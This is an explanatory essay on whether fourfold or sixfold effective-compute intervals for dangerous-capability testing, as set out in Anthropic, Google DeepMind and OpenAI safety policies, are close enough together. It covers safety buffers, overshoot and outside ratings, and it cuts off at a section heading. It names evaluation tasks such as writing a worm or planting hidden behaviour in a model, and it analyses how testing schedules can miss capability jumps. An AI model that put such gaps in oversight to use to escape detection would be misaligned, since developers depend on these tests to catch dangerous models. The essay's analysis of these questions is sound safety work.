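# Do fourfold to sixfold effective-compute intervals match the capability gains between AI model generations?

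## What effective compute is and how it came to space safety tests

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. Developers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. The results go out of date because the next model, or the same model after more training, may have abilities that the tested model lacked. Two developers therefore said they would repeat the tests each time a quantity called effective compute had grown by a fixed factor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose a factor of four in September 2023, and Google DeepMind chose six in 2024. Whether those intervals were short enough depends in part on what effective compute measures, and the two companies defined it differently.

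### Testing before a model is finished

A model can do harm before its developer sells access to it, so testing only the finished model before release can be too late. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices drawn up for an international summit, lists leaks, theft and the company's own internal use as ways this can happen. Theft is especially serious because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) estimated that a thief could almost certainly undo a model's safety training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

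The policy followed a format that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped develop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a format in which a developer states what level of ability it can handle with its present protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. One example was a model that could walk would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols in detail. Its developer would need to stop users from getting that help, and should build no more models of that kind until it had security good enough to keep the model from being stolen. The other example was a model able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. In both cases the protections have to be ready before the model gains the ability, so a test that only confirms the ability afterwards comes too late.

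A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

Overshoot means training a model past a threshold before any test has given warning. Continuous testing would prevent it, but Anthropic gave practical reasons why nobody does it. Developers train models in discrete sizes, interrupting a training run to test takes effort, and a serious test may take a long time because the testers probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it a little further to bring out what it can do). Anthropic also wrote that if a model overshot anyway, staff would lock down access to its weights (the numbers, set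 by training, that make up the model), and senior people, including the chief executive, would meet at once to decide whether to delete them.

Two precautions limit the risk. A developer can set its warning tests to trigger at a lower level of ability than the one it fears, and the gap between the two, measured in effective compute, is called the safety buffer. It can also decide in advance how much a model's effective compute may grow before the next round of tests, which is called the evaluation interval. Some companies use a simpler rule and test by date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes Microsoft's promise of a first-stage assessment at least every six months. But a fixed schedule doesn't reflect how much a model has advanced between tests, since some developers scale up tenfold in half a year and others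 hardly at all.

### Counting better methods as well as more hardware

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More of it generally produces a better model, but researchers also keep finding better network designs, training recipes and data that let a model reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of compute and these improvements in method. It is the training compute that an older method would have needed to reach the new model's performance.

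Suppose a company trains a model with one unit of compute, then trains its successor with two units and a new method that is twice as efficient. The old method would have needed four units to do as well, so effective compute has quadrupled while training compute has doubled. Under a rule that requires safety tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, the tests are now due. They would also be due if the company had used one unit again and found a method four times as efficient.

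The idea of effective compute is older than the safety policies. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared the compute used to train models in 2018 with the compute that scaled-up 2012 methods would have needed to reach the same ability. It estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown by a factor of 7.5 million in six years, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 25 and more computation a factor of 300,000. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, based on what the paper calls a naive extrapolation. That is a little over seven fourfold steps that a count of operations alone would have missed.

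Multiplying the two factors together is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) states the relation more carefully. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain in efficiency. If f is the same at every scale, effective compute is training compute times f. Often f varies with scale, so "twice as efficient" means little unless the scale is given. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that reduces the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for an enormous one. A developer that measures a new method on small trial models can therefore misjudge how much it raises the effective compute of its largest model.

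*GATE* raises another difficulty, which matters more for safety tests. Effective compute combines two kinds of progress, achieving existing abilities with less compute and producing abilities no model has had before, and new methods may be better at the first. Only the second can take a leading developer past a threshold that no model has yet crossed. The paper still treats effective compute as a useful abstraction, partly because major AI companies plan with it.

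### Three official definitions

Companies had to define effective compute when they wrote it into their safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company had rewritten in 2024, both differ from Anthropic's original wording.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, 2024–25 |
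|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of effective compute | Roughly the compute that training would have taken without improved pretraining or fine-tuning techniques | A measure of performance that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute | A K-fold rise is the improvement on relevant tasks that K times the baseline model's training compute would bring |
| How to measure it | By tracking how capabilities scale, for instance through prediction loss | With scaling laws | On a weighted set of datasets close to the thresholds, such as coding and science |
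| Growth that calls for new tests | Fourfold | Sixfold | Fourfold |
| Calendar rule alongside | Every three months | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods |

The prediction loss in the first column measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers can learn a good deal from it about whether training is going well, but it does not measure a model's abilities with weapons or hacking. Under the 2023 definition, the statement that a fourfold step cannot take a model from harmless to dangerous is therefore an empirical claim about how dangerous ability rises as loss falls, and it could be false.

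Google DeepMind's version relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. The company called the result a measure of performance, though it is based mostly on what goes into a model. It said that six times the effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure is close to the square root of six, the increase expected if a developer enlarged the model and its training data by the same factor. As with the 2023 definition, linking effective compute to any particular dangerous ability requires separate evidence.

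Anthropic later changed its wording to ask whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through full testing. A model met this standard if automated tests in the fields that bear on the risks showed a marked improvement, which the company "defined as 4x or more in Effective Compute". Under this definition, a new model has taken a fourfold step if it improves on the coding and science measures by as much as a fourfold scale-up of the old one would have, regardless of how much compute went into training it. A sudden jump on those measures therefore brings the next tests forward automatically.

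In this version, whether fourfold steps fit the gains in capability is therefore partly, but not entirely, a matter of definition. Coding and science scores may not move in line with the ability to carry out an attack, and even an ordinary fourfold gain may be too large a step close to a threshold. The definition also covers only the pretrained model, the product of the first large training run. Anthropic had no metric for post-training, which is everything done to a model after that run, so it put post-training under the six-month rule instead. The company described measuring effective compute as an open research question and reserved the right to replace the concept.

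The definitions should give similar results in ordinary cases. They can differ when a developer trains an existing model further on extra data, such as a large body of code, and the model's coding scores rise sharply while its general prediction loss hardly changes.

Other companies borrowed the vocabulary but used it less precisely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) provided for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled, but did not define the term. According to the policy METR quotes, the South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has "increased six times". A sixfold increase in a language model's performance is hard to define, but Naver treats the amount of computing as an indicator of it.

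### What it means for the steps to match

An interval matches capability gains if dangerous capability never grows more between two rounds of tests than the safety buffer allows for.

In a hypothetical example, a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 600, and the warning test is triggered from 100 upwards, which gives a sixfold buffer. The worst time to test is just below 100, when the model still looks safe. With a fourfold interval, the next test comes just below 400 and gives the warning well before the model becomes dangerous. With a sixfold interval, it comes just below 600, barely in time. With an eightfold interval, it comes near 800, when the model is already dangerous.

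Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer to go with its fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue while the tests ran. Google DeepMind intended its warning tests to flag a model before it came within sixfold effective compute of a critical level, which makes its buffer at least as large as its testing interval.

The condition is easy to meet on paper because the interval and the buffer are both measured in effective compute. But the threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice build a weapon, and nobody knows beforehand at what effective compute a model will acquire it. A sixfold buffer is therefore a forecast that a model that has only just triggered the warning test would need about six times the effective compute to become dangerous. If the ability improves faster than that, a developer can run every test on schedule and still overshoot the threshold.

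A large gain between two models therefore does not by itself show a mismatch, because a model far below every threshold can improve greatly and remain harmless. A model just below a threshold may cross it after only a small gain, and Anthropic allowed for this in 2025. If testing showed that a model was barely below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

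### Intervals, generations and releases

Public evidence about AI progress mostly compares one product with the next, and products do not line up with evaluation intervals. An interval is an amount of growth in effective compute. A generation is defined more loosely, as a family of models under a new name or number, usually built on a new and larger pretraining run. A release is the day a particular model becomes available to customers.

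One model generation can span several intervals. A training run that ends with a hundred times the effective compute of the previous model passes the fourfold, sixteenfold and sixty-fourfold marks during training. Anthropic therefore promised in 2023 to test a model mid-training if its effective compute had grown fourfold, and to do some fine-tuning of the unfinished model so that the tests would not underestimate its capabilities.

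Several releases can also fall within one interval. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A company can sell such a model under a new name without doing any more pretraining. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, a new model that was not "notably more capable" needed no further testing unless the responsible executive decided otherwise or six months' worth of post-training improvements had built up.

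A jump in hacking skill between two successive releases is therefore a gain per release. To judge whether that gain was too large for a fourfold interval, a reader also needs to estimate how much effective compute increased between the two models and how much of the gain came from post-training, which the later definition of effective compute leaves out.

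## The developers' case for fourfold and sixfold steps

In September 2023 Anthropic accepted that some training would always happen between tests, and that a model might cross a threshold during that training. It tried to limit the risk by combining a sixfold safety buffer with a fourfold evaluation interval. If all went to plan, the model would only just trigger the warning while still slightly below the level of concern, and Anthropic would then pause until the safeguards were ready.

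### Room to keep training while the tests run

Let T be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, B the buffer and I the interval between tests, with B and I expressed as factors of effective compute. In the worst case, a developer tests a model just below T/B, the level that would trigger the warning, and doesn't test it again until its effective compute has grown by the full factor I. The next test triggers the warning just below I × T/B, when the model can grow by a further factor of about B/I before it becomes dangerous. With Anthropic's sixfold buffer and fourfold interval, that factor is 6/4, or 1.5, which limits how much training can continue during the tests.

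The time a 1.5-fold margin allows depends on how long the training run has already lasted. On a fixed set of machines, compute accumulates in proportion to time, so a run that took two months to reach the test would need one more month to reach the threshold. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it wanted the testing and the decision that followed to take about a month at most, which fits inside the margin only if the run has already lasted at least two months. A run that reached the test after three weeks would leave about ten days. These figures are rough because, as the company noted in 2023, a model's performance may not rise in step with compute in the middle of a run.

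If the trigger point is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the first test to reach it leaves between 1.5-fold growth, in the worst case, and sixfold growth before the threshold, with a median of threefold.

The division shows that a sixfold buffer covers a fourfold interval, but not that a fourfold interval is small enough. A fortyfold interval with a sixtyfold buffer would leave the same factor of 1.5. However, a sixtyfold buffer would require a test that gives warning when a model has a sixtieth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A wide buffer also causes false alarms, which make a developer stop, or pay for stronger security, long before the model could hurt anyone. Anthropic treated too wide a buffer as a fault. If a model triggered a test but analysis showed that the buffer was more than sixfold and the model was nowhere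 near the next level of risk, the company would write new tests and continue training.

Anthropic also intended the buffer to help cover abilities that a test in the middle of training might miss. Because of the buffer, the company expected that it would seldom have to withdraw a product if someone later found a way to get more out of the model. In the worst case, the fourfold interval leaves only a factor of 1.5 of the sixfold buffer to cover the time spent testing, the understated abilities and the later discoveries.

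The company wrote that for more dangerous models it might test at every doubling of effective compute instead of every fourfold increase, or widen the buffer to allow for the pace of post-training improvements. Testing at every doubling with the same sixfold buffer would leave a threefold margin in the worst case.

### Google DeepMind's equal buffer

Google DeepMind derived its buffer from its testing interval. In May 2024 it said its early warning tests would flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing, so the buffer had to be at least sixfold in effective compute.

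If the buffer B and the testing interval I are both sixfold, B/I is 1. A model that narrowly avoids triggering the warning at one test is next tested when it reaches the critical level, so training cannot continue during that test without passing the level. The company did not say it would pause training while the tests run. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), it promised tests frequent enough to give notice before a model reaches a threshold, but in the worst case an exactly sixfold buffer gives no notice.

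Sixfold was a minimum, however. Google wanted to be confident that a model would trip the tests before it came that close, which probably meant setting the trigger lower. The buffer might therefore have been wider, but the company didn't say by how much. It also said that if a model tripped the tests before the right protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

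Google explained its sixfold step only by estimating that the model would be about 2 to 2.5 times larger. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. If both grow by the same factor, a sixfold increase in compute makes the model larger by the square root of six, which is close to the upper estimate. If better methods make training 1.5 times more efficient, computation rises only fourfold and the model doubles in size, which matches the lower estimate. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's fourfold step corresponds to a model twice as large trained on twice as much text.

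This makes either step sound modest, but it is irrelevant to how much more dangerous the larger model is. Google cautioned that effective compute and model size are not directly related.

### OpenAI's twofold trigger

In December 2023 OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including when effective compute grew more than twofold or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". It gave no reason for choosing a factor of two. OpenAI seems to have doubted that tracking growth in effective compute would be enough, since it would not have needed to mention breakthroughs if effective compute reflected every improvement in method as soon as it appeared. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI explained that it had kept the word "scaling" out of its policy's name because capability can rise dramatically without a significant increase in scale.

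OpenAI relied on forecasts rather than a buffer. Its restrictions applied if a model reached a given level of risk or if staff predicted that it would. In one of its hypothetical examples, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and now expect the next model to reach the highest level of hacking risk within six months, when its training ends. The company then halts that model's training until it has protections in place. Such a forecast depends on knowing how dangerous abilities grow with scale, which OpenAI listed as a subject for future research.

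The table compares the schemes. The last column counts the test marks that a model passes while its effective compute grows a hundredfold.

| Scheme | Interval | Buffer | Growth left in the worst case | Tests in a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 | 6 | 1.5-fold | 3 |
| Anthropic's idea for higher risk levels, with the same buffer | 2 | 6 | 3-fold | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 | 6 or more | None, if the buffer is exactly 6 | 2 |
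| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 | None stated | Unknown | 6 |

### The premises

**Effective compute ranks models by how dangerous they are.** The buffer also requires dangerous ability to grow fairly smoothly between tests, because a sudden jump could take a model from below the warning level to above the threshold in one step. The developers had good evidence that general performance improves smoothly. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2024 that early work on scaling had made it very predictable how good a model would be with a given amount of extra compute. But none of the three companies' policies contained a curve relating effective compute to skill at hacking or weapons work.

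Staff at the companies also disagreed on whether a single scale could be enough. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, expected most dangerous capabilities to be highly correlated, so that measuring any one of them would be enough. OpenAI tracked each kind of risk separately because abilities in different fields may improve at different rates. If OpenAI was right, a fourfold step in general performance could be a much larger step in one dangerous field.

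**Developers know what a model can do when it has a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one.** Without that knowledge, they can't write a test that triggers a warning at the right point. Anthropic's 2023 policy included one worked-out test, for the ability to survive and spread without human help. It had five sample tasks, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to poorly secured machines or planting hidden behaviour in an openly available language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, on the reasoning that developers could easily improve a 10% success rate. Passing half the tasks triggered the warning.

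Anthropic said it chose the 50% mark to implement the safety buffer, but it gave no measurement connecting 50% with a sixfold gap in effective compute. The scale is also coarse, because with only five tasks a model crosses the mark by going from two passes to three. Elsewhere in the same policy, the company used a 50% success rate on these tasks to define the dangerous level itself. Read literally, that puts the warning and the threshold at the same point and leaves no buffer. The relation between the two was still unclear in 2024, when a commenter on *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's account of putting the policy into practice, had to guess that the company's "yellow line" was at least sixfold below its "red line".

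Anthropic had not yet published any warning tests for misuse in biology and hacking. It wrote of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem, including which capabilities matter and how much added risk is meaningful. By May 2024, according to Joseph, the company was asking models multiple-choice questions on biology, on the reasoning that a model that did not do much better on them probably couldn't help an attacker much. The company also ran trials comparing people who had Claude and a search engine with people who had only the search engine. Such tests can give some reassurance about the present model, but they don't measure how much more effective compute it would need to become dangerous.

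Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how much scale-up would bring a significant risk of catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with a buffer of a definite size. If the tests trigger a warning only fourfold below the danger point, the 1.5-fold margin is gone. With a warning only threefold below it, a model can become dangerous between two tests that both take place on time.

Google DeepMind had done more research on this premise. Dragan and colleagues cited predictions by expert forecasters and work by the company's safety team on estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. They presented this as material for a future warning system. The framework, which the company called exploratory and based on preliminary research, contained no test or score that marked a point sixfold below any critical level.

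The developers' case assumes that tests take place on schedule and reveal what a model can do. The policies were promises about the future, so they could not contain evidence that the tests would happen on time. Anthropic's commitment was firmer than Google's. Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct" its tests, and a designated officer was to report any shortcomings to the board each quarter. Google wrote that it was "aiming" to test at sixfold intervals and hoped to have the framework working by early 2025.

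Testing on schedule is of little use if the tests miss abilities that the model has. Anthropic planned to use the best elicitation methods it knew, spend up to about $1,000 of computing on each attempt at a task, and have a person read the records to find out why the model failed. At that rate, ten attempts at each of the five tasks would cost at most about $50,000. Computing was therefore cheap, and the main obstacle to testing more often was probably the staff time and the fine-tuning. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on a model's capabilities. Hubinger was more confident, saying that researchers did know how to test capabilities effectively. One commenter replied that testing effectively for misuse would require elicitation methods as good as any that people might invent later.

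Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and other post-training. This works only if three months of such gains add less than the buffer allows, and neither company offered evidence that they would. Anthropic still had no metric for these gains in 2024, when it lengthened the period to six months.

Joseph's account suggests why the gap may have seemed tolerable. He said pretraining had historically taken perhaps 99% of the compute in many cases, so a rule based on pretraining covered nearly all of it. But a small share of the compute can produce a large share of a model's ability. Anthropic's own definition of its next danger level included any model that would become dangerous after further post-training costing less than 1% as much as its total training.

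Having two separate rules is also a problem because a model could nearly reach both limits before its next test. A model whose effective compute has grown 3.9-fold and which has had eleven weeks of better fine-tuning triggers neither of Anthropic's 2023 rules. Google's buffer had the same problem, since it was worded as sixfold effective compute "or 3 months of fine-tuning".

### Later explanations by staff

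Staff at both companies discussed the policies in public without explaining the choice of four or six. Joseph told 80,000 Hours why a model has to trigger the warning tests before it has the dangerous ability, but said that designing the policy was not his direct role. Dragan and colleagues gave no figures for the interval. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval without giving a reason for the number. Hubinger declined to discuss the details of Anthropic's policy under a post meant to be about such policies in general.

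## What critics and raters say about the spacing

Outsiders criticised the lack of explanation for the numbers from the start. Some only wanted the reasoning behind fourfold steps, which a developer could supply by publishing its calculation. Others thought the steps were too far apart. A more basic objection is that a safety buffer of any size is inadequate, because it leaves open what a developer should do when it is unsure about the next step. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety policies, gave Anthropic full marks for specifying a testing interval, regardless of its length.

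### Why four?

In 2023 a participant in an online forum asked whether a developer could realistically keep testing a model throughout its training, since a proper test involves fine-tuning. Someone replied that Anthropic had promised to keep to its fourfold and three-month rules even in the middle of a training run. The questioner then asked why Anthropic had picked four, accepting that good tests take considerable effort but thinking that tests a fourfold step apart could miss a lot once models became very large. The questioner would have been very keen to know what a half-trained model could do if it already had three times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

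Suppose a company had tested a model at GPT-4's level and found no warning signs. Under Anthropic's rules, a successor with three times as much effective compute could go untested for up to three months. If the buffer really was sixfold, the successor would still have less than half the effective compute of a dangerous model, but if the buffer was threefold, it could be almost at the threshold. Whether a fourfold testing interval is small enough therefore depends on how strong the evidence is for a sixfold buffer.

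Neither Anthropic's 2023 policy nor its 2024 revision answers the question. A fuller answer would need evidence about how quickly models improve after a test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' policies for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Under one of their criteria, a company earns credit for stating the size of its safety margin and justifying it with forecasts based on the pace of earlier post-training improvements. They also wanted the margin to reflect the type of model, because a reasoning model can often do better by using more computation on each task.

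No company scored above 50% on this criterion. Anthropic, which shared the top score with Microsoft, said it left headroom in case someone stole or modified a model in the months after testing, but called the effects very difficult to estimate.

### Coarse steps and an overestimated buffer

Google's sixfold interval drew stronger criticism in 2024. By then, OpenAI had promised tests at every doubling and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. One commentator who compared the three policies thought any such framework was far better than none, but considered sixfold steps borderline at best. Google had also said only that it aimed to test at that interval, and critics pointed out that its document never used the word "commit".

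The same commentator doubted that OpenAI would keep its stricter promise to test at every doubling of effective compute. Outside estimates suggested that this would mean four to eight rounds of tests during GPT-5's training, each with a pause, and even four seemed to the commentator more than the company would accept. Four doublings are a 16-fold increase in effective compute, and eight are a 256-fold increase. Over the same range, a fourfold rule requires two to four rounds and a sixfold rule one to three. If each round took the month that Anthropic allowed for testing and deciding, and training stopped throughout, a 256-fold increase would mean eight months of waiting under OpenAI's rule and three under Google's sixfold rule.

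The commentator mainly argued that the further a developer trains without testing, the more it relies on abilities growing smoothly with compute. Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous at six times the effective compute at which its warning test triggers, but the real factor, b, is smaller. If b is also smaller than the effective-compute interval between tests, I, and the trigger point is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a model goes from the trigger point to the danger point without a test is 1 − ln b / ln I.

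| Real gap between warning and danger | Tests at every doubling | Fourfold interval | Sixfold interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4-fold | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| 3-fold | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| 2-fold | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 71% | 77% |

A company that tests at sixfold intervals risks getting no warning if it overestimates its buffer at all. With fourfold intervals, the real buffer can be a third smaller than estimated before that risk appears, and with tests at every doubling it can be two-thirds smaller. The calculation favors developers because it counts a test just below the danger point as a success, even though that leaves no time to act.

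The bottom row also weakens the case for shorter steps. If a dangerous ability develops so suddenly that the real gap is only 1.5-fold, a company that tests at every doubling runs twice as many tests as it would under a fourfold rule and still misses it about two times in five.

The developers' most obvious defence is cost, which the forum questioner partly accepted. They can also point to their rules requiring tests after a set period. A developer that scales up tenfold in six months grows about 3.2-fold in three, so Anthropic's original three-month rule would have required tests slightly before the fourfold mark. After Anthropic lengthened the period to six months, the fourfold rule would apply first, at about three and a half months. The commentator on Google's framework welcomed its three-month rule for fine-tuning but saw no reason to expect tests scheduled by date to catch problems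 reliably.

Developers may also test earlier than they promised. Anthropic had raised the possibility of testing more dangerous models at every doubling. In a later version of its framework, Google wrote that it "may run early warning evaluations more frequently", or change the score that triggers a warning, if it judged from the rate of progress that its buffer was no longer adequate. Google also said it would carry out a new risk assessment if an updated model had meaningful new capabilities. Stelling and colleagues objected that by the time a company notices a jump in ability, the jump may be too large for it to prepare protections. They recommended frequent tests at a steady pace, so that testing would not depend on someone noticing a jump first.

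### The decision a buffer leaves open

Anthropic sorted models and the protections they needed into numbered AI Safety Levels. In 2023 its models were at level 2, and level 3 required stronger security and stricter controls on use. Another critic of the company's first policy thought buffers were helpful but not a good solution, because a model would still eventually cross from level 2 to level 3. The critic considered it safer for that to happen at a company that already had level 3 protections.

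In the critic's example, researchers at Anthropic think there is a 10% chance that the next fourfold step will produce a model that the tests place at level 3. The critic was unsure whether 10% was low enough to go ahead, or how burdensome it would be to introduce the protections early. A defender of the policy replied that a company can make a warning almost as certain as it likes by using more sensitive tests. The defender agreed that the chance of a missed warning was too high to dismiss, but considered this an engineering problem rather than a flaw in the policy's core assumption.

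More sensitive tests make an unnoticed crossing less likely, but they widen the buffer and so cause more false alarms. A wide enough buffer amounts to the critic's proposal to have the protections ready before the step begins, so the remaining disagreement is about how early to prepare them.

Shorter steps do less to solve the critic's problem. If a fourfold step has a 10% chance of producing a level 3 model and a company splits it into two doublings, each doubling has a chance of about 5%. The company finds out sooner if the model has reached level 3, but the overall chance of reaching it is the same. Over five successive fourfold steps with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one produces a level 3 model rises to 41%.

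A company has to know how much risk it is willing to take before it can decide whether 10% is acceptable. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would assess whether a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold, but gave no probability for "unlikely". Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance numerically, as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability. None scored more than 10% on the easier task of attaching probabilities to scenarios described in words. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the policies which of these companies would go ahead in the critic's example.

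The critic also questioned what a company gains by scaling up until its test results require it to stop. If stopping is meant to give researchers time to make advanced AI safer, they might not achieve much more with a model just short of level 3 than with the level 2 models they already had.

### What the ratings reward

Stelling and colleagues drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, supporting the scores with quotations and reasons, and two other researchers reviewed the initial scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

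To fully meet one criterion, evaluation frequency, a company should regularly repeat its tests using its best elicitation methods, schedule them by both time and growth in effective compute, and clearly justify that schedule. The table includes G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and Magic, which builds models for writing code.

| Company | Schedule | What the assessors found missing | Score |
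|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Nothing | 100% |
| Naver | Sixfold performance or three months, whichever is sooner | A definition of performance, and a schedule based on the amount of computation | 90% |
| Microsoft | Six months | A link to effective compute | 75% |
| G42 | Six months | A link to effective compute, and a statement that the period allows for post-training improvements | 50% |
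| Magic | Three months | The same two things as for G42 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed interval | The size of the buffer, and what determines how often tests take place | 10% |

Amazon, Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI all scored 0%. In 2023, OpenAI had promised tests at every doubling of effective compute, but the assessors found it unclear how often the company would test under its later framework. They listed Google's removal of its set schedule among the changes that lowered that company's scores.

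These scores depend more on how a company words its schedule than on how often it tests. Magic's three-month interval received the same score as G42's six-month interval, and Microsoft's six-month interval scored higher than both. Naver lost marks for not defining performance, and the assessors did not comment on whether a sixfold step was too large. They gave Anthropic full marks without citing any reasoning for its fourfold interval, although they required a clear justification. They also quoted the passage in which Anthropic extended its calendar period from three months to six, and did not deduct marks for the change.

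Similarly, they wrote that Anthropic would have scored higher for its escalation procedures if it had kept the more detailed ones in its first policy, which mentioned a quantitative safety buffer. They did not discuss whether sixfold was the right size for the buffer.

The assessors acknowledge that their scores record whether a company describes a process, and that a company can do well with one that is "poorly calibrated, overly permissive, or ineffective". They give the example of a company that defines its capability thresholds clearly but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before deployment. The same could happen with intervals, since a company that promised tests at every fortyfold increase in effective compute and every two years would have named both a compute interval and a time interval. The assessors said that judging quality would have required internal documents and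 data on whether the protections work. They did not judge whether fourfold or sixfold steps were small enough.

A published interval is still useful because outsiders can check whether the company keeps to it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its main procedures. Such a review could confirm that tests took place at every fourfold increase without assessing whether fourfold was the right interval.

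A company that tests often can still score 0% if it makes no public promise to do so, because Stelling and colleagues looked only at published frameworks. They also reported the view that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, which is an argument for letting developers choose when to test.

Two of the companies had rules that did not involve effective compute. Magic would begin a full programme of dangerous-capability tests once a model solved more than 50% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. When the company set that limit, the best public model it listed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.8%. Magic promised to halt further development if its tests were not ready when a model passed the limit. Unlike a compute interval, this rule ties the start of testing to a measured ability, but a programming score is little evidence of a model's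 abilities in biology.

Microsoft would assess any model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It called the link between pretraining compute and performance imperfect and planned to revisit the threshold as training became more efficient.

The frequency criterion has little effect on a company's overall result because it carries 1.25% of the total weight. Full marks on it contributed 1.25 of Anthropic's 34 points. The assessors disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

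Other ratings cover more than written policies. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has 33 indicators in six areas, and the scorecard AI Lab Watch is similarly broad. SaferAI's own first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. These differences in scope can change the results considerably. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues, who counted only the commitments in each company's framework, gave them 20% and 21%. An overall grade for so many subjects cannot show whether the raters thought a fourfold step was too large.

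## How much capability a fourfold step should add

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind published a curve relating effective compute to dangerous ability, but public research is enough to draw a rough one. That research relates compute to prediction loss, loss to success on tasks, and effective compute to time. The curve is rough because researchers disagree about how fast training methods are improving.

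### From compute to prediction loss

No model can predict text perfectly, because several next words are often plausible. Prediction loss therefore has a floor, and more training shrinks only the part above it, called the reducible loss. The reducible loss falls roughly as a power of compute. If the exponent is 0.05, fourfold compute cuts it by about 7% (4^−0.05 ≈ 0.93), and sixfold compute cuts it by about 9%.

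The 0.05 is an assumption, and a published fit gives larger cuts. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 training runs from the coloured dots in an earlier paper's chart and fitted this formula to them:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A developer that quadruples compute and uses it most efficiently doubles both N and D. The second term then shrinks by 21% and the third by 22%, so the reducible loss falls by about 22%, three times as much as with an exponent of 0.05. A sixfold increase in compute cuts it by 27%.

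The same improvement is small as a share of the total loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter, the formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Quadrupling compute lowers the total to 1.94, a drop of less than 2%. These percentages don't measure how much better the model becomes at any particular task.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They also argue that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure it is based on.

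### From a smooth gain to success on a task

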